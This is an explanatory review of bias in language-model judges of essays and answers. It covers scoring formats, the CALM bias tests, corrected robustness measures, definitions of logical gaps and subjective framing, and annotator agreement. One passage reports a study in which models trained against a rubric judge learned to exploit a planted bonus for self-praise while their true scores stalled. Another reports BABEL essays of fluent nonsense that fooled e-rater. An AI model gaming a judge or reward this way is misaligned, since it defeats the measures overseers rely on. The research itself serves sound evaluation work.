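# Bias in LLM judges of analytical writing: style, slant and logical gaps

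## What is a model judge, and how is its bias measured?

A model judge is a language model that evaluates texts such as essays, reports or other models' answers. It returns a score, a preference between two texts or a list of criteria met, often with a short justification. A judge is biased when its verdicts shift systematically with something irrelevant to the quality being judged, such as the length of a text or the order in which two answers appear.

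Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice of using a language model as a judge and published the first systematic study of it, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Others had already tried the idea, as had the team itself in a blog post. Chat assistants answer open requests, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, that have no single correct answer. Older automatic measures compared an answer's wording with a reference text, which is a poor test when many different answers would be good. Human readers can judge such answers, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the judge and compared its preferences with about 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 votes from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other.

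### Marks, comparisons and rubrics

In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one text and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues described both methods. They also described giving the judge a reference solution, which suits a maths problem better than an essay on the causes of a war.

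The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of texts, so 30 essays need 30 single marks but 435 pairwise comparisons. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that single marks may miss small differences between texts and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. The two formats can also rank the same texts differently. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet fail to prefer A when it sees them side by side. Pairwise preferences can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

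Rubric scoring gives the judge a written list of criteria, often with weights. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and sort rubrics by how finely they divide the task. With a holistic rubric, the judge makes one overall judgement. With an analytic rubric, it gives separate marks on dimensions such as clarity or use of evidence, and with an atomic rubric, it answers a series of yes-or-no questions. The total for an atomic rubric is typically the weighted share of criteria that the text meets.

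Model judges have three main uses. The first was in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Zheng and colleagues' MT-bench has 80 questions with follow-ups. HealthBench, a later benchmark, has 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's grading method to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The judge, GPT-4.1, checked 41,180 criteria in separate requests. Of these, 28,962 described content that the summary should include and 12,218 described content that it should avoid.

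Model judges are also used in training. A model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 answers per prompt and had a small judge, GPT-4o-mini, score them with a rubric written for that prompt. The resulting model did up to 31% better on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that simply scored answers from 1 to 10. A biased judge does more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

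Teachers need a mark for each student more than a winner from each pair, so essay grading mostly uses pointwise marks, given either to the whole essay or to each criterion in a rubric. Much of the research on bias, however, comes from pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers, so its results should be applied to essay grading with some care.

### Reliability, validity and the parts of a score

A judge is reliable if it gives the same text the same score each time, and valid if its scores track the quality the assessor set out to measure. A judge that gave every essay a 7 would be perfectly reliable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction from the social sciences to model judges, along with the corresponding one between random error, which scatters scores, and systematic error, which pushes them in one direction.

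Papers do not always separate reliability from validity. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, count agreement with human assessments as one of two parts of reliability. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also treats the validity of judgements as part of reliability. It is therefore worth checking what was measured when a paper calls a judge reliable. Zheng and colleagues did distinguish consistency from accuracy. Adding three sample judgements to the prompt raised the share of cases in which GPT-4 made the same choice after the answers swapped places from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they left the samples out of their standard prompt, partly because a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

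Even a genuine reliability statistic can mostly reflect the batch of answers being marked rather than the judge's accuracy. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against ten-item lists, having constructed the answers so that the correct verdict on every item was known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge got 4.72% of items wrong. Its verdicts had a Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures how strongly a test's yes-or-no items correlate with one another, of 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. When Zhu ran simulations that held the error rate fixed and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

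*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between steadiness and validity. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits were harmless, such as a new clause order or a different format. Others changed the right answer, for example by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins or by deleting a "may". Three human annotators, who did not know which version was the edit, decided which edits made the claim stronger. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Chen and colleagues compared the judges at settings where each kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. Without that condition, a judge that changed its verdicts at random would appear to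 detect meaningful edits.

A simple equation organises all of this. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise is the part of a judge's error that changes when the judge reads the same text again, so it averages out over many readings. Bias remains because it pushes the text's score in the same direction every time. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe true quality directly. Suppose a judge gives an essay 7, 8 and 7 on three readings. The spread gives some indication of the noise, but the average of about 7.3 could come from an unbiased judge scoring an essay whose true quality is 7.3, or from a biased judge adding 1.3 points for polish to an essay whose true quality is 6. More readings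 by the same judge cannot show which explanation is correct.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a known bias. One judge scored the answers, a second checked for a chosen feature such as open self-praise, and answers with that feature got a bonus of 0.5. Because the researchers knew the bonus, they could track a model learning to earn it during training. In six of eight set-ups, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. When a bias has not been added deliberately, researchers commonly use one of three other methods to deal with the unknown quality term.

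### Matched pairs, regression and expert marks

A matched pair consists of two versions of a text that differ in one controlled respect. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \Delta\,\text{quality} + \Delta\,\text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

If the edit doesn't change quality, the quality term drops out and the unknown quality of the original no longer matters. Averaging over many pairs then reduces the noise. In the cleanest example, Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers, then swapped their order. The answers themselves stayed the same, so any systematic difference had to be bias. GPT-4 kept its choice in 65.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The test is harsh because the answers were deliberately close in quality.

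Most edits are more likely than a swap to change something unintended. Chen and colleagues wanted to pad sentences without changing their claims, but the model generating the padding kept inserting phrases like "as is well known", which assert something that wasn't in the evidence. Annotators found that the claim had changed in about two thirds of 46 padded sentences. Rewording the instructions three times did not help. An automatic check against a list of such phrases reduced the share to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed too often about whether added detail changes a claim, so the team dropped its padding tests. Without this kind of human check, a study may report bias when the judge's response was partly justified by a change in the text.

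The result also depends on which answer researchers edit. If a judge penalizes padding and researchers pad only the weaker of two answers, the judge will still choose the stronger one and appear unaffected. If they pad the stronger answer instead, the bias shows up as wrong verdicts. Even with careful editing, matched pairs show only that changing a feature in isolation can change a score, not how much that feature contributed to the scores of ordinary essays.

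Regression can use existing texts without rewriting them, and it can examine many features at once. Researchers measure features of each text and estimate how strongly each one predicts the judge's marks when the others are held constant. *JudgeProfile* (2026) does this for pairwise choices, using 87 text attributes and a separate regression for each judge so that the judges' weights can be compared.

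This method brings back the quality term, because a feature that correlates with the score may also correlate with real quality. Suppose each extra unit of a feature adds *b* to the judge's bias and goes along with *c* of true quality. A regression of marks on that feature alone returns *b* + *c*, and the two can't be separated using the marks alone. In Zhu's constructed answers, sentence count had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of correct elements. A perfect judge would reproduce that correlation exactly, and a careless analyst would diagnose a length bias. The link with quality can differ from feature to feature. Wang and colleagues counted how often their planted features occurred in successful answers early in training. On one dataset, the odds of self-praise in a successful answer were about half those in an unsuccessful one (an odds ratio of 0.53), whereas certain favoured words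 were slightly more common in successful answers (1.09). A model judge decided which answers were successful, so these ratios are approximate. Adding expert marks to the regression as a control helps to the extent that the experts noticed the quality that goes with the feature.

The third design compares the judge directly with experts, which adds an outside view of quality and can show whether the judge is too lenient or too harsh. In Zhu's data, the judge accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. The overall error rate of 4.72% doesn't show this leniency, which is the most important finding for anyone using the judge to set a pass mark.

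Expert marks also contain bias and noise. The gap between judge and expert therefore measures only how far their biases differ, and it misses any weakness they share. Agreement can also come from surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on only the surface features of two competing answers. On five public sets of labels, these predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the verdicts, where guessing would match about 50%. They matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-bench, the benchmark behind the original claim of 80% agreement. A judge could therefore get a good part of the way to 80% without weighing the content, and agreement alone cannot rule that out. The human voters may still have weighed the content, since better answers may well have looked different on the surface.

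### The CALM catalogue and its measures

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gathers twelve bias tests into one benchmark, CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). Most of the tests use matched pairs in the pairwise format. When a test needs text to be rewritten, a language model is prompted to do it. Later studies have borrowed much of the benchmark's vocabulary.

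| Bias | What the test varies |
|---|---|
| Position | The order of the answers |
| Verbosity | Length, through padding |
| Compassion fade | Names of well-known models in place of neutral labels |
| Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer one answer |
| Distraction | An irrelevant remark about one answer's author |
| Fallacy oversight | The reasoning, which the edit breaks while keeping the final result |
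| Authority | An invented citation |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone |
| Diversity | A note about the author's identity |
| Chain of thought | An instruction to reason before deciding |
| Self-enhancement | Whether the judge itself wrote the answer |
| Refinement awareness | A notice that the answer is a revised version |

The two main measures are the robustness rate (RR), the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, and the consistency rate (CR), the share that stay the same when the judge receives the original prompt again. In the position test from the 2024 results, GPT-4o changed about 22 verdicts in 100 when the answers were swapped (RR = 0.776). On the same dataset, it changed between 7 and 8 in 100 when the original prompt was repeated (CR = 0.925).

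That last figure is why the robustness rate misleads by itself. It counts every changed verdict against the edit, including those that would have changed anyway. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this in an October 2026 study of typed decision models, a new class of model that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. They define the excess as the share of verdicts that change after the edit minus the share that change on a plain repeat:

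$$E = (1 - RR) - (1 - CR) = CR - RR$$

If a judge has a CR of 0.95 and an RR of 0.80, it changes 5 verdicts in 100 on a plain repeat and 20 in 100 after the edit, so the excess is 0.15. In one of the study's control tests, the researchers added a note that the author of one answer was a software engineer. Qwen3.8-27B changed about 8 verdicts in 100 after the note and about 9 on a plain repeat. The excess is roughly zero, although the robustness rate of 0.92 might on its own suggest a small bias.

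The excess tends to understate the edit's true effect. Only two verdicts are possible, so if the edit flips a verdict and chance flips it back, the change isn't counted. If the edit changes a share *q* of verdicts and chance independently changes a share *r*, the excess equals *q*(1 − 2*r*). In the example, *r* is 0.05, so an excess of 0.15 corresponds to a true effect of about 0.167. Lukassen and colleagues show that even without independence, the excess cannot exceed the true effect, provided that chance flips verdicts on edited prompts as often as on repeated ones.

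So far a stable verdict has been good news, because the edit gave the judge no reason to change. In the fallacy oversight test it is bad news. The researchers take the better of two answers and wreck its reasoning while keeping its correct conclusion. The other answer is now the better one, and a judge that reads the argument should switch. A verdict that stays put means that the judge missed the flaw. Ye and colleagues treated an unchanged verdict as the desired outcome throughout. Lukassen and colleagues reverse the count for this one test and take the unchanged verdicts minus the changes due to chance:

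$$E = RR - (1 - CR) = RR + CR - 1$$

With the same numbers, 0.95 and 0.80, this formula gives 0.75. The judge that seemed mildly suggestible when the edit was irrelevant has now overlooked the planted flaw in about three out of four cases. Readers therefore need to know what the edit did before they can tell whether a high robustness rate is good.

The size of the excess matters as well as its sign, because when a judge is very consistent, even a handful of flips is statistically significant. Across the eight typed decision models, 81 of 88 combinations of model and test showed a significant excess. Lukassen and colleagues therefore call an excess a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 0.05, meaning at least 5 wrong reactions per 100 beyond chance. Of the 88 combinations, 43 met this threshold. The cut-off is a judgement call, and they also report results for 0.02 and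 0.10. Correcting for chance can also reverse a comparison. The typical typed decision model looked steadier than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests by robustness rate alone, but in only three by excess.

By this measure, some of the 2024 findings no longer hold for newer language models. Position was the best-known bias of model judges, and in the new tests it still changed an excess of 37 verdicts in 100 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. The excess was no higher than 6 for any of the five language models from 2026, and none met the criterion for a bias. A claimed majority no longer swayed them enough to count as a bias either. All eight typed decision models, however, showed a position bias, although every prompt told them to ignore the order. Cues in the prose, such as emotional tone, still swayed the newest judges of both kinds.

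An edit also flips more verdicts when the contest is close. Among the typed decision models, in most tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. An edit changes the winner only if its effect outweighs the difference in quality, so a test built from pairs of very unequal quality will make almost any judge look robust. In 2024, Ye and colleagues also found more bias on the dataset where the paired answers were closer in quality.

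This matters for essay marks because a mark can move without any winner changing. Lukassen and colleagues also looked at the probabilities behind the verdicts. In four of the tests, including position and bandwagon, they found that on 19 to 24% of prompts the probability shifted by more than 0.10 but the verdict did not flip. For a judge that gives marks, the natural counterpart of the excess is the average change in the mark after an edit, compared with the change when the unedited text is marked again. Their study did not test judges that score single texts. Every item also had a reference answer or a label naming the better response, and they caution that judgements without such a reference may depend more on tone and style.

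## What are logical gaps and subjective framing, and how are they marked in a text?

An essay on the causes of a revolt has no reference answer. To test whether a judge overlooks weak reasoning in such an essay, researchers need a definition of weak reasoning that different readers can apply to the same paragraph with similar results. Argumentation theorists supplied workable definitions decades ago, but getting readers to agree when they apply them has been much harder.

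### Logical gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* entry describes an argument as premises, a conclusion and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used other terms in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The claim is what the writer wants readers to accept, the grounds are the facts that support it, and the warrant is the rule that allows the step from grounds to claim. Suppose a historian writes that a guild's records stop in 1520, so the guild probably dissolved that year. The warrant is that guilds usually kept records for as long as they existed. Toulmin's model also includes backing, which supports the warrant, a qualifier, such as "probably", and a rebuttal, which is a circumstance that would defeat the claim, such as a fire in the archive.

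Writers rarely state their warrants. J. Anthony Blair, who helped found informal logic, the study of everyday argument, recalls that he and his colleagues first saw warrants as unexpressed premises. In a chapter of Ribeiro's *Rhetoric and Argumentation in the Beginning of the XXIst Century* (2009), he explains that he came to treat a warrant as a general licence to infer claims of one kind from facts of another kind. The difference affects how a writer can repair a gap. A writer can supply a missing premise by adding a fact, but if no acceptable rule connects the grounds to the claim, the writer needs different grounds or a weaker claim.

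An argument can be good without being deductively valid, meaning that its premises, if true, would guarantee its conclusion, so invalidity alone can't define a logical gap. In one of Blair's examples, a promise to read your daughter a bedtime story is a good reason to do it, even if you miss half a football match. But the promise doesn't guarantee that you should read it, because if the house catches fire you should save her instead. Most historical arguments also support their conclusions without guaranteeing them, so a test of strict validity would find a gap in almost every paragraph.

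Blair and Ralph Johnson proposed asking whether premises are relevant, acceptable and sufficient. The corresponding types of fallacy are irrelevant reason, problematic premise and hasty conclusion, as Hitchcock (2014) notes in a review of Blair's *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) adapted the tests for research on assessing texts automatically in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, and relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion. Premises are sufficient if together they make it rational to draw the conclusion. An argument that passes all three tests is cogent.

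An argument has a logical gap when its premises are irrelevant to its conclusion or insufficient to support it, and no reasonable unstated premise would fix the problem. The unstated premise must be reasonable because anyone can close any gap by adding "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". A premise is reasonable if the intended readers would grant it without argument. Toulmin held that warrants depend on the field, so a step that economic historians accept may need defending to literary scholars.

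This definition excludes several things that resemble gaps:

- **A harmless unstated premise.** A historian may write that a pamphlet was in the local dialect, so townspeople could follow it when someone read it aloud. The missing premise is that townspeople understood their own dialect, and no reader needs to see it.
- **A factual error.** If the guild's records actually ran until 1540, the historian's premise is false, but the step from premise to conclusion is as good as it was before.
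- **A named fallacy.** This is a label for a recurring kind of mistake, such as *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, which infers a cause from a sequence. Wachsmuth and colleagues treat any fallacy as a breach of one or more dimensions of quality. Some breaches are not gaps, such as an unjustified appeal to emotion, and plenty of gaps have no traditional name.

Cogency is one of three main dimensions in Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy. Effectiveness is success in persuading the audience, and it includes credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement. Reasonableness is how well an argument helps settle the issue, including whether the writer answers foreseeable objections. With their sub-dimensions and an overall rating, these make 15 dimensions. A judge is therefore right to credit clear, well-arranged prose, but that credit shouldn't raise the mark for reasoning.

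### Subjective framing

The standard classification of biased language comes from a study of Wikipedia edits. *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) compared the wording of passages before and after Wikipedia's editors changed them to restore a neutral point of view. It found two classes of bias. In a sample of 100 edits, 57% corrected framing bias and 43% corrected epistemological bias.

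Framing bias comes from subjective or one-sided words. One editor changed "liberated" to "captured" in a sentence about Israeli forces and the eastern half of Jerusalem. Another replaced "fantastic reproductions" with "accurate reproductions". Epistemological bias is subtler, because it changes how believable a statement seems. Writing that research "revealed" an effect presupposes that the effect is real, while "indicated" leaves open whether it is. Replacing "stated" with "claimed" casts doubt on the speaker.

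This second kind of bias can understate or overstate how settled a claim is. A hedge such as "possibly" can be biased if it casts doubt on something that everyone accepts, and "revealed" is unbiased if nobody disputes the finding. An annotator therefore has to know the state of the debate as well as the meaning of the words. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) later added a third class, demographic bias, for presuppositions about groups, such as the assumption that all programmers are male. This class made up 11.7% of cases in the paper's data.

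A writer can also sway readers without loaded words, by selecting which information to present. *NeuS* (2022), which studies news summaries, distinguishes this informational framing bias from lexical framing bias, which comes from wording. The rating guide in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) likewise counts selective emphasis and the omission of relevant details as framing bias.

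Much of this work takes neutrality as the goal, which suits an encyclopedia. Recasens and colleagues contrast reference works with editorials and debates, which openly take a side. A humanities essay also has to take a side, so an assessor can't treat every departure from neutrality as a fault.

| Feature | Example from an essay on a revolt | Is it a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Defended thesis | "Print did more than taxes to spread the revolt, for the following reasons" | No, a humanities essay is supposed to defend a thesis |
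| Admitted standpoint | "I write as a historian of printing and say little about taxes" | No, since readers can allow for it |
| Loaded wording | "The presses awakened a silenced people" | Yes, if the wording takes the place of a reason |
| One-sided selection | Counting the rebel towns that had a press and leaving out those that had none | Yes, if the missing evidence could change the conclusion |

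Subjective framing is loaded wording or one-sided selection of evidence that isn't justified by the text's argued thesis or admitted standpoint, and identifying it takes judgement. If an essay argues at length that the capture of a city was a liberation, the word "liberation" states its thesis. But admitting a standpoint doesn't entitle a writer to omit evidence that would overturn the argument.

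### An invented example

The two paragraphs below are invented, along with the province and all the figures. The fluent version has a logical gap:

> In the twenty years before the revolt, printing presses spread through the province, and with them a new spirit of defiance. By the eve of the rising eleven towns had a press, and nine of those eleven took up arms. Pamphlets, read aloud in crowded taverns, awakened a people whom their rulers had long kept silent. The pattern reveals what cautious historians hesitate to admit: without print there would have been no revolt.

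The plain version has a conclusion that its evidence supports:

> Eleven of the province's twenty-five towns acquired a printing press in the twenty years before the revolt. Nine of those eleven joined the revolt, as did six of the fourteen towns that had no press. Letters from rebel leaders in four towns describe meetings at which someone read printed pamphlets aloud. Some rebels therefore used print at their meetings, but a town did not need its own press to join the revolt.

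An annotator might mark them as follows.

| Version and passage | Reasoning | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent: "a new spirit of defiance" | No evidence of a change in mood | Presents an interpretation as a fact |
| Fluent: "nine of those eleven took up arms" | Relevant grounds | One-sided selection, since it omits the rebel towns without a press |
| Fluent: "awakened a people" | No evidence that pamphlets changed anyone's mind | Loaded wording |
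| Fluent: "reveals what cautious historians hesitate to admit" | Gives no reason for the claim | Presupposes that the claim is true and that its opponents are timid |
| Fluent: "without print there would have been no revolt" | The main logical gap | None, as a bold thesis is allowed |
| Plain: "So did six of the fourteen" | Relevant grounds | Includes the awkward evidence |
| Plain: "Some rebels therefore used print" | Follows, if the letters are genuine (a harmless unstated premise) | None |
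| Plain: "a town did not need a press of its own" | Follows from the six towns | None |

The main gap in the fluent version is between showing that something spread before the revolt and showing that it was necessary for the revolt. Bridging that gap takes a warrant such as "whatever spread shortly before a revolt, and was common in the rebel towns, was necessary for it", but taverns might well meet those conditions too. A stronger unstated premise, that the rebels had no other way to spread their message, would close the gap. A sceptical historian would dispute that premise, though, so the writer has to argue for it.

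The paragraph hasn't justified its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Even the six rebel towns without a press don't refute it, because pamphlets could have reached them from elsewhere. The framing makes the gap harder to notice, because "reveals" presents the claim as fact when readers should be asking for a reason.

These paragraphs differ in style, evidence and conclusion, so they are not a matched pair. A matched pair that isolates the logical gap would consist of the fluent paragraph and a copy with only the last clause changed, perhaps to "print helped the rebels to reach the public".

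### Turning the concepts into scores

One method is span marking, in which an annotator highlights a passage and attaches a label. This works well for a loaded word but less well for an omission, such as a missing premise or a group of towns left out of the analysis, because there are no words to highlight. The annotator has to attach the label to the conclusion and describe the omission in a note.

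Another method is to list what is missing. *EduResearchBench* (Yue, Di and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for educational research writing, gives a model a template for reviewing a paper. The model must identify the core claim of each section, then map which claims support which and mark weak or missing links. It then writes "logic gap alerts", each with a location, a reason and a suggested fix. In a good alert for the fluent paragraph, the location would be the last clause, the reason would be that sequence and overlap don't establish necessity, and the fix would be either a comparison with towns that print never reached or a weaker conclusion.

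The template also requires a rating of the paper's logical coherence, from excellent to poor. No rule connects the alerts to this rating, so a model could list a serious gap and still choose "good". A separate judge then scores the review from 1 to 5, partly on whether it contains invented problems. Yue and colleagues had five experts compare the outputs of two models, but they did not report how often experts agree on where a gap lies.

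Most studies use ordinal scales, whose steps have an order but not necessarily equal spacing. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score short arguments from debate websites from 1 to 3 on each of the 15 dimensions. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) covers 5,285 arguments. Its annotators scored only cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality, using questions based on the finer dimensions as a guide. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues used a five-step scale for "logical robustness". They prompted the model judge to look for contradictions, logic gaps and unsound reasoning, and to ignore factual correctness.

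Small wording choices can change what such a score means. Spiliopoulou and colleagues showed human annotators a scale whose middle step means that the annotator can't tell whether the reasoning is correct. A middle score therefore records uncertainty, but averaging treats it as middling quality. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) simplifies the definition of sufficiency to mean that no other reason is necessary to reach the conclusion. Read literally, that definition would fail an argument with a harmless unstated premise, though Wachsmuth and colleagues' definition would pass it.

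Prompts for detecting bias have the same problem. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) uses one that defines framing, epistemological and demographic bias, then instructs the model to label a statement as biased or neutral, name the type of bias and give a one-sentence reason. A statement with even slight bias counts as biased. That threshold is sensible for Wikipedia, but in an essay it would give a single strong adjective and a wholly one-sided account the same label. The model would also judge the statement without any argument the writer had made for it.

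### How much do annotators agree?

Raw agreement can be misleading because annotators sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha (α) also corrects for chance, but it works with more than two annotators and can treat a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

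Published agreement figures vary widely. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, compared the scores that Wachsmuth and colleagues' experts, students and crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) gave the same debate arguments. Two other studies report much higher agreement. *What Pulls the Strings?* (2025) applied the taxonomy to discussions of software usability, and *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) covers the grading and internal structure of essays.

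| Study | What annotators labelled | Who they were | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachsmuth and colleagues | Cogency | The two of three experts who agreed most | α = 0.44 |
| Romberg and colleagues | Cogency, same arguments | All three experts | α = 0.37 |
| Romberg and colleagues | Cogency, same arguments | Students | α = 0.23 |
| Romberg and colleagues | Cogency, same arguments | Crowd workers | α = 0.10 |
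| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Logical robustness of model answers | Three trained annotators per answer | α = 0.14 |
| *What Pulls the Strings?* | Dimensions of argument quality | Researchers with a codebook | mean κ = 0.77 |
| *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* | Which parts support or attack which | Three annotators | α = 0.58 |
| *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* | Overall essay quality | Two annotators | α = 0.95 |

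The experts' figures are striking because these people had helped to write the taxonomy. In a pilot with seven of its authors, α was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension, and they refined the guidelines before the main study. Wachsmuth and colleagues point out that at least two of the three experts gave the same cogency score in 91.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because at least two of three people choosing at random on a three-point scale would agree 78% of the time, and if nobody used the top score, at least two would always agree.

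Asking annotators a simpler question doesn't necessarily make them agree more. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes an earlier project by Gretz and colleagues that asked crowd workers whether they would recommend an argument to a friend preparing a speech. Their average agreement was κ = 0.12.

Clear instructions and a narrow subject may explain some of the high figures. In the software study, the researcher who checked the labels had also worked on an earlier stage of the analysis. The school essays are more informative because two markers nearly always agreed on an essay's overall quality, while agreement on which statements supported which was much lower. Part of that difference comes from earlier disagreements about where each statement began and ended. Even so, agreement on a grade is poor evidence of agreement on the underlying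 reasoning, which annotators must assess to mark gaps.

For logical robustness, all three annotators chose the same score for 87% of answers, yet α was only 0.14. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute such results to a known weakness of chance-corrected measures when almost every label is the same. But the low α may also mean that annotators disagree about which answers have gaps. Suppose two annotators read 100 answers and each flags 10 for a gap, with only 2 flagged by both. They agree on 84 answers, including the 82 that neither flagged. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so κ is 0.11. Almost all their agreement is on answers that neither flagged, and each annotator saw no gap in 8 of the 10 answers that the other flagged.

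Annotators in that study passed more than 97% of attention checks, but a person can pass these checks without following an argument. The checks used scrambled sentences, deleted characters and answers to the wrong question.

Biased words are hard to locate too. Recasens and colleagues showed each of 230 Wikipedia sentences to ten crowd workers and asked for the one word that introduced bias. Only 30% of the answers matched the word that the editor had changed. This test is somewhat harsh, since a different but equally slanted word counted as wrong. Any two workers agreed in 40.7% of cases, against 5.1% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.38.

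### What low agreement means for a judge

Low agreement limits how well any judge can appear to perform. Suppose α is roughly the share of variation in one annotator's scores that all annotators have in common, and the rest is independent from person to person. A judge that captured the common part perfectly would then have this correlation with the average of *k* annotators:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}}$$

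With α = 0.37, the ceiling on a judge's correlation with human scores is about 0.61 against one expert and 0.80 against the average of three. With α = 0.14 and three annotators, it is about 0.57. By these rough estimates, a correlation of 0.5 could mean a weak judge in one study and a nearly perfect one in another. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that model judges matched people better on the dimensions where people agreed more, such as completeness and helpfulness.

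A judge trained on the labels also learns the habits of the people who supplied them. Romberg and colleagues compared experts with students and calculated that a model that perfectly predicted one group's average cogency scores would miss the other's by an average of 0.70 points on a scale from 1 to 3. For comparison, a model that always answered 2 would never be wrong by more than 1 point.

Some of this disagreement is error and some is legitimate, and Romberg and colleagues did not try to separate the two. Two historians who both read the fluent paragraph carefully will still disagree about its gap if only one of them accepts that the rebels had no other way to spread their message. An average score hides this disagreement, but only 24 of the 103 datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed kept the individual scores.

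The scores may also fail to separate reasoning from persuasion. Wachsmuth and colleagues' experts gave scores for cogency and effectiveness that correlated at 0.81. Sound arguments may persuade better, or the experts may have let one impression influence both scores. A judge trained on such labels would have little chance to learn the difference, because few arguments are labelled as persuasive but unsound.

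Researchers can avoid part of the problem by planting a gap in an existing text, as in the fallacy oversight test, because they then know where the flaw is. They still need readers to confirm that the original passage was sound and that the edit created a gap that no reasonable premise could fill.

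## Do judges prefer long and fluent prose?

Long before language models were used to grade essays, early scoring programs rewarded length and long words. Ellis Page, who pioneered automated scoring in the 1960s, noted that a computer could not tell whether a writer had chosen apt words, but could count how many were not on a list of common words. Writers with better diction probably use rarer words, so the count could stand in for diction. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that the method had barely changed fifty years later. E-rater, the scoring program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), scored vocabulary by the rarity and length of the words, and development and organisation by the number of sections and their average length.

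In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of fluent nonsense. A typical sentence is "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." All four scoring programs the team could access gave BABEL's essays high scores. Perelman submitted 38 of them to e-rater through a practice site for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and every one scored at least 4 out of 6. Sixteen got the top score, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long.

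In response, ETS researchers trained a classifier that told BABEL essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018, *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*). It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real test responses, and human markers had already given all 76 the lowest score or judged them unscorable. Perelman objected that no student could run BABEL in an exam, but that students could easily memorise rare words and pad their essays. The evidence on rare words is mixed. In an earlier ETS experiment described by Cahill and colleagues, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left e-rater's score unchanged for 80 to 90% of essays.

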